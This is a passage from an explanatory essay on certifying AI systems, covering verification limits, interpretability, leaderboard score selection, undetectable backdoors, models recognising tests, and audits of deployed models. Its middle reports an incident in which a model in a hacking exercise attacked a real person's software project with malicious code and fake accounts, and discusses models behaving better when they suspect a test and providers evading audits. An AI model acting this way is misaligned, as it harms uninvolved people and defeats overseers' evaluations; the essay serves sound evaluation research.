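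*BEAVER* (2025) examines the possible answers to a prompt instead. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a verifier can follow the most likely continuations and add up the probability of those that violate a rule. *BEAVER* checks every answer whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance against the rule. The paper proves that no other method can do this with fewer runs of the model, and reports tests on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language.

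This is much closer to what a certifier needs, but it suits short answers best. If each token in an answer has a probability of 90%, an answer of 100 tokens has a probability of about one in 38,000, and one of 500 tokens about one in 10²³. A tolerance of one in a million would cover the first answer but miss the second, even though the second is typical. Each result also holds for only one prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research on verifying transformers has mostly addressed robustness to altered inputs, not the probability of rare harmful outputs.

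A verifier also needs a formula for the property it checks, and nobody can write one for "harmless advice", however much computing power is available. Telling someone to take two tablets may be correct for an adult and dangerous for a child, and its safety also depends on the tablets, the person's other medicines and what the person has already taken. A formula that sorted every possible answer correctly would be a perfect detector of harmful advice, and a developer who had it could use it to block the bad answers. This is the specification gap, the difference between what people want from a system and what anyone can state precisely enough to prove.

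Researchers tried to bridge this gap for the competition's chatbot filter, which has to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. They took real questions and produced variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing. A language model turned each variant into 30 numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box that contained the results. The property to be proved is that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly.

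It held for only 418 of the 1,080 boxes, although the designers had trained the filter specifically to be stable inside them. A failure may be harmless, since the point where the filter fails may not correspond to any sentence. A success is also limited, because the proof covers a filter with 4,000 parameters but not the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers, and a user may phrase the same question in a way that falls outside the box.

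Using another neural network to judge harm does not solve the problem either. At best, a verifier could prove that the model never produces an answer the second network would reject, so the proof would be subject to all of that network's mistakes.

Certifiers can still make progress by choosing requirements narrower than "harmless". For a system that screens job applicants, they can require that two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex get the same decision. Such a requirement compares several runs of a network, and the competition's language for stating properties gained support for requirements of this kind in 2026. For the bank's card-fee assistant, certifiers can require that any fee it states matches the price list. Ordinary software can check each answer before the customer sees it, so nobody has to prove anything about the language model.

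### What interpretability adds

Interpretability research tries to find out what the parts of a network do. The natural parts to study are neurons, the network's individual arithmetic units. But for years, most researchers considered neurons in language models too muddled to study directly, because one neuron could respond to several unrelated things. In an image network, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the neurons' activity into cleaner components. The drawback for certification is that the explanation describes only an approximation of the network.

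Several studies from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a computation through neurons requires no more components than tracing it through the output of sparse autoencoders. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published estimates for the open language model Qwen3-32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. When a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

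Researchers at Anthropic reached a compatible result in November by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, adds the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel, subjects that look unrelated if one considers only what activates the neuron.

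Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds. Even at face value, they leave 2% to 4% of the neurons' positive and negative sides unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two sides, so that is between 65,000 and 130,000 sides. A certifier who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour cannot ignore that many.

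Knowing what each part does is also different from predicting the whole. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how well short written descriptions predict the behaviour of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, another AI model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since random text rarely resembles the subject of the description. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions clearly contain real information, but a simulation that leaves about a quarter of the repairable damage in place is far less precise than a formal proof.

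The task may also grow with the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. An assessor explaining one output of the largest model therefore has many more neurons to consider, however clear each one is. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that a main purpose of interpretability research was to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which is also what a certifier most needs.

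A plausible explanation of a neural network can be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper points out that several popular interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations of networks whose parameters are random. An assessor should therefore run the same method on a randomised copy of the network and accept a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the real one.

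With such controls, evidence from inside a network is most useful for refuting a maker's claim. Suppose the bank says its assistant ignores customers' nationality. The assessor can look for neurons that respond to nationality, switch them off and see whether the answers about fees change. If they do, the claim is false. If they don't, the test supports the claim only weakly, because other neurons may carry the same information. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

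Examining a model's neurons can help an assessor check a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such a model could pass a black-box test because it no longer answers the questions, but examining its neurons gives the assessor a reason to reject the developer's claim. They also found that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model.

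An assessor could responsibly certify a limited claim, such as that a named method detected a planted behaviour in 48 of 50 trial models but found no sign of it in the model being assessed. That result would not justify certifying that the model has no dangerous behaviour, because the search covers only behaviours that the assessor thought to look for and the method can detect.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team moved from seeking a full understanding of how networks work to the narrower goals of investigating unwanted behaviour and monitoring models from the inside. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. A monitor of a model's internal activity is easier to certify than an explanation of the whole model, because it gives a yes-or-no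 output that the assessor can compare with known cases. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons picked out by their descriptions detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An assessor can measure the miss rate of either kind of monitor with ordinary statistical tests, without relying on an interpretation of the neurons.

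## Guarding the test against the system and its maker

Statistical testing works only if a system behaves the same way during the test as it does in use. In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had certified all of them.

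### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

In the official test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds and instruments measure the exhaust. The fixed sequence makes results comparable between cars but also makes the test easy to recognise. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulators' notice, which lists steering, speed, running time and air pressure among the signals the software used to detect the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

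More laboratory tests would not have helped, because even a thousand clean runs on the rollers would have been strong evidence only about how the cars behaved on rollers. The existing checks on cars in use had not revealed the problem either. Manufacturers ran most of those checks themselves, and the EPA tested only a few dozen cars a year.

Outsiders found the gap by measuring the same pollutants on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired engineers from West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how the engineers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them over set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington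 State. Two of the three cars also went through the laboratory test, so the engineers could compare each car's emissions in both conditions. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

The regulators then investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software. In conference slides, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the funding for the road study at about $69,000, which is roughly 14 cents for each affected car in the United States.

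An inspector with the source code could in principle have found the software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests, but similar behavior in a neural network would not appear as readable lines of code. Training can also produce a model that behaves better when its input looks like a test, even if nobody intended the deception.

### Submitting the luckiest version

A maker can also mislead an assessor with a system that behaves the same everywhere, by testing many versions and reporting only the best score. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the test has 1,000 questions. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the score, is

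√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

If the maker tests 20 equally good versions and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.87 standard errors too high on average. The top-scoring version will therefore score about 82.4%, although it is no better than the others. With a pass mark of 82%, a single version would have about a 6% chance of passing, but at least one of the 20 would pass about 70% of the time. The effect is smaller if the versions get the same questions right and wrong, because their scores then rise and fall together.

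*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, then the most influential public ranking of language models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Singh and colleagues found that companies could test several unreleased versions there without publishing the results. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

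Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site, so they could try the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model under different names, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four competitors in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine competitors in between.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores were not evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but a maker who can publish either score still benefits by choosing the higher one. LMArena also said that any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024.

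The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues describe their own simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 versions should score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. With fewer votes the gain is larger. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. With margins that wide, the luckiest of 27 copies would gain about 21 points, enough to overtake the four competitors ranked between the two copies.

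New votes gradually remove this advantage, because they measure the released model again without selection. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, still lets companies test multiple unreleased versions and see the results privately. If a company then releases one of them, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This is a reasonable way to correct for luck in a ranking that collects votes every day, but a certifier who tests once and issues a four-year certificate has no later results to correct the first one.

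New votes do not remove the advantage of choosing or training a version to suit the test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test of 500 similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, so the result does not carry over to votes by people. Even so, the experiment shows that a maker can double a model's score on a test by training it on similar questions.

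Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the operator's first reply skipped over the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish the best. He also argued that the unpublished scores would help people judge how good a company is at building useful models. A certifier can use these scores too. If 19 of a maker's 20 versions failed, the certifier has good reason to test the twentieth again.

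### What no tester can find

A maker who intends to deceive can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets the maker change the system's output by slightly altering the input. A contractor who builds a credit-scoring network for a bank could use one to get any application approved. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a maker can hide some backdoors from every assessor with realistic computing power.

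Their theorem for black-box testing applies to any classifier. Even if the assessor can query both the original network and the backdoored version, no practical procedure has more than a negligible chance of finding an input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which few people would doubt because websites and software updates already depend on them to prove where data came from.

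A stronger theorem covers assessors who have the whole network, including its parameters and training data. For certain simple learning methods that build on randomly chosen features, it shows that these assessors cannot tell a network with a backdoor from one without. The proof assumes that specific mathematical problems are hard to solve, one of which is closely related to those behind newer encryption standards. The result holds even if the maker has to use a prescribed training algorithm and prescribed data, as long as the maker controls the random numbers used in training.

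An assessor can still measure ordinary performance with a random sample of loan applications. The two networks agree on practically every input that anyone without the secret will try, so the sample gives the correct error rate for honest applicants, but it cannot certify that the network has no backdoor. The theorem for assessors with full access does not cover the deep networks behind modern language models, and Shone and Dunlap found that examining neurons helps auditors discover planted behaviours. However, a search that finds nothing cannot rule out a backdoor of the kind the theorem describes.

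*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) showed that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. A simple case is a network meant to compute a function f for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, on numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. Instead of giving the network x, the user picks r at random, gets the network's answers for x + r and r, and subtracts the second from the first. Each of these inputs is completely random on its own, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the network. If the network is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes errors rarer.

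This requires knowing in advance that the correct answers follow such a rule. The proofs cover several families of mathematical functions, but nobody knows a comparable rule for whether a photograph contains a pedestrian. For images, the vote over noisy copies described earlier offers partial protection. Its guarantee holds regardless of how the maker trained the network, so no trigger smaller than the certified radius can change the result of the vote, though a larger one might.

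### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In tests from late 2025, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 suggested that it might be being tested less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could recognise tests when asked.

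A model that recognises a test can distort the result if it then behaves differently. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its test runs and never fails in those, while its failure rate is u in all other runs and in real use. The test will show a failure rate of (1 − r)u. If the bank's card-fee assistant gives one wrong answer in 100 to customers but recognises 90% of the test questions as a test, the assessor will measure one error in 1,000, which just meets the limit. A longer test would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

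The most detailed measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, which made them after an incident in its own tests. In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and safeguards against misuse off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the owner to accept it. No real harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

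Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report what happened when the institute put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same type. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read its written reasoning to see why it held back in the other runs:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
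|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
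| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The institute therefore could not say with confidence whether the newer models were safer or only better at recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree on which explanation is right.

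Recognition could explain the whole drop in attack rate from Mythos 5 to Opus 5 only if Opus 5 recognised nearly all of its runs. By the formula, if Mythos 5 recognised 2% of its runs, its attack rate in the rest was about 61%. With no real improvement, Opus 5 would have had to recognise more than 98% of its runs, and behave well in all of those, to show a rate of 1%. If it recognised only half, its attack rate in the other half would be about 2%, a thirtyfold improvement.

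Nobody can measure recognition well enough to decide between these cases. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so counting mentions in its reasoning undercounts recognition. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases. That figure may be too high, because being asked can prompt the model to consider the possibility. An assessor could instead compare only the runs that show no sign of suspicion, but those runs may differ in other ways, such as by ending before the model had an opportunity to attack.

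An assessor needs to know the reasoning behind a result, as the two scores of 0% show. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, which is more reassuring. But even setting aside whether it recognized the test, 300 runs without an attack support only the claim that its attack rate is below 1%. Since the runs came from 100 scenarios repeated three times, that upper limit could be as high as 3%.

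A model that takes its surroundings to be fake can also behave worse in a test than in real use. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, so the 32% figure may overstate how often it would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model writes that nothing is real. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated, but they were real. Models also make this mistake outside tests. OpenAI has reported that in 0.76% of its internal use, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation.

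Asking a model how it would behave cannot replace observing what it does. The researchers replayed the July incident with a simulated internet and added information that the software's owner was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked separately it usually said that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they acknowledged the harm when asked.

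### Secret questions and realistic conditions

Keeping the questions secret stops a maker from training on them. Secrecy works best when the assessor runs the system on the assessor's own computers, because a maker that hosts the system receives every question the assessor asks. After a test hosted by the maker, the assessor needs new questions for the next one. Singh and colleagues note that companies running their own models receive all the questions that Chatbot Arena's visitors put to those models.

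This takes little effort for the bank's assistant, since customers supply new questions every day. Writing new programming tasks takes much more effort because each needs a careful check. Scores from two sets are also comparable only if the sets are equally hard. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. OpenAI could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their methods. An assessor could reduce the problem by publishing each set of questions after retiring it and letting a second assessor check the current set in confidence.

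A model can recognise that it is being tested even when the questions are new. The institute's scenarios were new, but several models still suspected their purpose. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff, despite the engineers' initial precautions.

Testing in real conditions deals with this more directly, and regulators chose it for cars. Even before the Volkswagen case became public, a European Commission working group was planning to add road tests to type approval, according to ICCT (2014). That report compiled measurements from 97 trips in 15 diesel cars. Road results vary with traffic, weather and the driver, so a road test needs a looser limit. When the EU introduced its road test in 2017, it at first let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen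 oxides.

An assessor could test the bank's assistant in a similar way by having staff pose as customers at unannounced times, or by checking a random sample of real conversations. The first takes some staff time, and the second requires access to private conversations. Neither can start until the assistant is in use, so the bank would have to begin with a small group of customers.

Testing under real conditions is much more dangerous when the system can attack computers. The model's internet access made the July test realistic, but it also made real people targets. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. Its simulated scenarios cannot harm anyone, but a model may recognise them as simulated. An assessor can make the simulation more convincing, for example by replaying tasks from real use with simulated results, but would then have to show that the model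 does not recognise the improved version either.

### Counting the attempts

Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a few private versions at a time, for example three. LMArena defends private testing because it helps companies find their best model. Both can be right if the maker chooses its best version with one set of questions and the certifier tests that version with another. The maker can then run any number of private tests without reporting them or distorting the final score.

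The certifier does need to count attempts at the certification test itself. An assistant whose error rate is exactly at the bank's limit has a 5% chance of answering 3,000 questions without a mistake. If a maker submits 20 such assistants, or submits one 20 times, retraining it and facing new questions each time, the chance of at least one pass is 64%.

If the certifier knows there will be up to 20 attempts, it can restore the original 5% by doubling the test to 6,000 questions. This also makes certification harder for makers of good assistants, because an assistant ten times better than the limit would fail 45% of the time instead of 26%. The certifier could reduce that failure rate by making the test still longer and allowing a few errors.

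The count has to include attempts with other certifiers, or a maker could try several and mention only the one that issued a certificate. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, partly addresses this in Annex VII, which requires a provider applying to a notified body to declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another.

### How much access an assessor needs

More access lets an assessor answer questions that outputs alone cannot settle, but each level has its own cost and leaves something uncertain:

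| Access to | What the assessor can do | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's online service | Measure outputs | The maker sees the questions |
| A copy on the assessor's computers | Keep the questions secret | The assessor must protect the copy from theft |
| The model's full written reasoning | Count the runs in which it mentions a test | It may recognise a test without writing so |
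| The parameters | Examine neurons, prove narrow properties | Some backdoors remain undetectable |
| Training data and records | Check whether the maker trained on similar tests | The records may be incomplete |
| The training itself | Supply the random numbers, confirm the records | Expensive, and possible only before the model exists |

The institute's investigation shows the value and limits of the third level. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute the models' full reasoning, which it needed to learn that only practical obstacles held some models back. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task. They lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model, so they could not confirm this or check whether the newer models had trained on scenarios like those in the test.

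An assessor with access to the system's parameters could also look for internal activity that accompanies suspicion of a test, suppress it and run the scenarios again. A sharp rise in attacks would suggest that the system had attacked less because it recognised the test. An unchanged attack rate would be weaker evidence that recognition had no effect, because the assessor might have suppressed the wrong activity.

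*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for US regulation based on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs, would require a company to get the regulator's permission before training a very large model. While monitoring the training, the regulator would set the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. Monitored training would help with the problem of records. But the company would know the experiments in advance, so the regulator would have to keep some of its own tests secret. The proposal acknowledges that the regulator would need strong security for its information and staff, since its files would be valuable to the company's competitors.

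Annex VII of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives a notified body access to the data a provider used for training and testing. The body can obtain the model's parameters only on a reasoned request, after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking compliance and found them insufficient. This protects trade secrets and works well if a failed check prompts the assessor to ask for more. But a system that detects that it is being tested can pass, which gives the assessor no reason to request the parameters.

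## Checking that the deployed system is the certified one

An assessor tests one copy of a system, but customers use other copies, or the same online service months later. These can differ from the tested version even if nobody has announced an update. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from 2025. In three incidents, rogue employees or faulty updates changed the chatbot Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone noticed, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model.

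Some sellers also have a motive to switch models, because a smaller one is cheaper to run. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of the 24 endpoints they tested (online addresses that each serve one model), 11 gave answers that did not match the patterns typical of the advertised model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through all three resellers. These results don't prove which models the resellers were running, but a clinic that bought access from one of them could not rely on a certificate for Gemini.

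### What the certificate should name

The bank's card-fee assistant might run on a language model that another company hosts. Several parts of it could change without the bank noticing:

| Part | Possible silent change | What the certificate should name |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (also called weights) | The host switches to a cheaper model | A hash of the files |
| Number format | The host stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 | The format |
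| Serving software | The host installs another version | Name, version and settings |
| Sampling settings | The host raises the temperature, which makes word choice more random | The values |
| System prompt | An employee adds an instruction | The full text or its hash |
| Filters | An engineer loosens a threshold | Version and thresholds |
| Tools and data | The host turns on web search, or the bank edits its price list | Permitted tools, the source of the price list and who may edit it |

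The certificate should name every part of the system that could alter the results the assessor relied on. For the price list, it should specify the source and the editing procedure rather than the contents, because otherwise the certificate would become invalid whenever the bank changed a fee.

Technical schemes for checking a deployed model need a similar list. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes one that includes the parameters, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. It leaves out filters that run as separate models, unless the provider registers them separately.

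### Comparing the files

If an inspector has the files, a cryptographic hash is the simplest check. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. Changing a single bit produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but two people can confirm that they have identical copies by comparing 64 characters.

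Models with identical parameters can still behave differently. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (*The Silent Hyperparameter*, 2026) ran several models on the same type of chip with a reference program and five other popular serving programs. One small reasoning model solved 78% of a set of school maths problems with the reference program but only 62% with Ollama, one of the other five. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. The researchers traced such differences to default settings and to small rounding errors, which can change one token and then everything after it.

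A hash can also be too strict, since converting the parameters to another file format changes the hash even if every number stays the same. And hashing a file on a disk does not show whether the server loads that file. The assessor should therefore hash the whole package, including the serving software, settings, prompt and filters, and find some way to confirm that the server is running that package.

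### Comparing the answers

Customers of an online service usually can't see any files, but they can compare its answers with those of a reference copy. Exact comparison fails because language models choose words partly at random, so Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses 25 prompts, for example the beginnings of Wikipedia paragraphs. The auditor sends them to the service and to the reference copy, about 10 times each, with the same settings.
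2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. The auditor averages this similarity within the reference answers (A), within the service's answers (B) and between the two sets (C). The distance between the models is A + B − 2C.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation 1,000 times with both sets drawn from the reference copy, which shows how large the distance gets by chance. If the service's distance exceeds 95% of these values, the auditor concludes that the service differs.

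Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and the reference copy answers "yes" 70% of the time while the service does so 90% of the time. Two answers from the reference copy match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), two from the service match 82% of the time, and one from the reference copy matches one from the service 66% of the time. The distance is 0.58 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be zero if both answered "yes" equally often.

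The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. In trials with compressed models and models that hide a watermark in their text, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit parameters, but it usually detected even a short period of further training.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. All served Llama models, whose parameters Meta publishes. Eleven endpoints differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. The researchers had set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so they would expect fewer than one such result by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though the team says it did not share the results with any provider before publication.

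A failed test is a reason to assess the service again, but it does not show that the service is worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. The auditor also needs a reference to compare the service against. If the model's parameters are secret, the assessor could record a large set of its answers during certification to serve as the reference.

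### Where answer tests fail

A provider can easily defeat the test by sending only some requests to a compressed copy of the model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. With smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from a compressed copy. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power, perhaps because their trials also included watermarks and stronger compression. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style distinguished compressed copies from originals only about as well as chance.

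A provider can also detect the audit and send its questions to the real model, much as Volkswagen's cars detected laboratory tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes the audit harder to detect by using ordinary prompts and sending each one to the service only once. The auditor ranks the service's answer among 100 answers from the reference copy, and every rank is equally likely if the models are the same.

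Honest providers choose their own temperatures, default prompts and repetition penalties, so a test must tolerate these differences. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted both earlier tests to do so, but neither ever detected the substitution when 10% of 200 requests went to another model. Their own method measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, corrects for the overall temperature, and counts the answers that remain extremely improbable. This helps separate the two cases because honest settings mostly shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and setting.

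Even this method flagged 4-bit copies in at most 1.3% of audits when the answers were short. It also almost never detected the previous release of one model on its developer's own platform when the answers were long. A certifier can use a more sensitive test than Mei and colleagues could, because a certificate that fixes the temperature and system prompt leaves fewer legitimate variations for the test to tolerate.

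Chauvin and colleagues detect changes without a reference copy by comparing a service's current answers with its earlier ones. At the lowest temperature, a model should always output its most probable token, but for some prompts two tokens are practically tied and the answer varies. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the answers disappears. The auditor finds five such prompts and sends each one three times at every check. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. They confirmed one of these from the provider's change log, which showed that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters now went to a different model with 14 billion.

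Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year at the low prices of the models in that study, but the researchers found suitable prompts for only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method also does not show whether a change is a harmless repair or a harmful one, or whether the service was running the certified model to begin with.

### Replaying the service's own answers

Auditors can check a language model much more precisely if the provider shares the seed, the starting number from which a program generates the model's random choices. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) give the seed to an auditor with a copy of the model, who can then work out which token the model should have chosen at each position. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match, and rounding explains the rest. The method separated 4-bit copies from originals almost perfectly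 after 300 tokens, but small changes in temperature were harder to detect when the auditor used a different type of chip from the provider's.

Replay also helps when a provider mixes models or recognises audits, because the auditor can check answers that customers have already received. If 10% of the answers come from another model, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Customers should supply the answers themselves, since a provider could leave answers from the other model out of its log.

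### Asking the hardware

Remote attestation lets a computer's own chips report which program it is running. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the operator's other software cannot read or alter. The check has four steps:

1. The customer or assessor sends a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot reuse an old report.
2. The processor supplies a hash of the software it loaded when the protected environment started.
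3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a secret key whose authenticity the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
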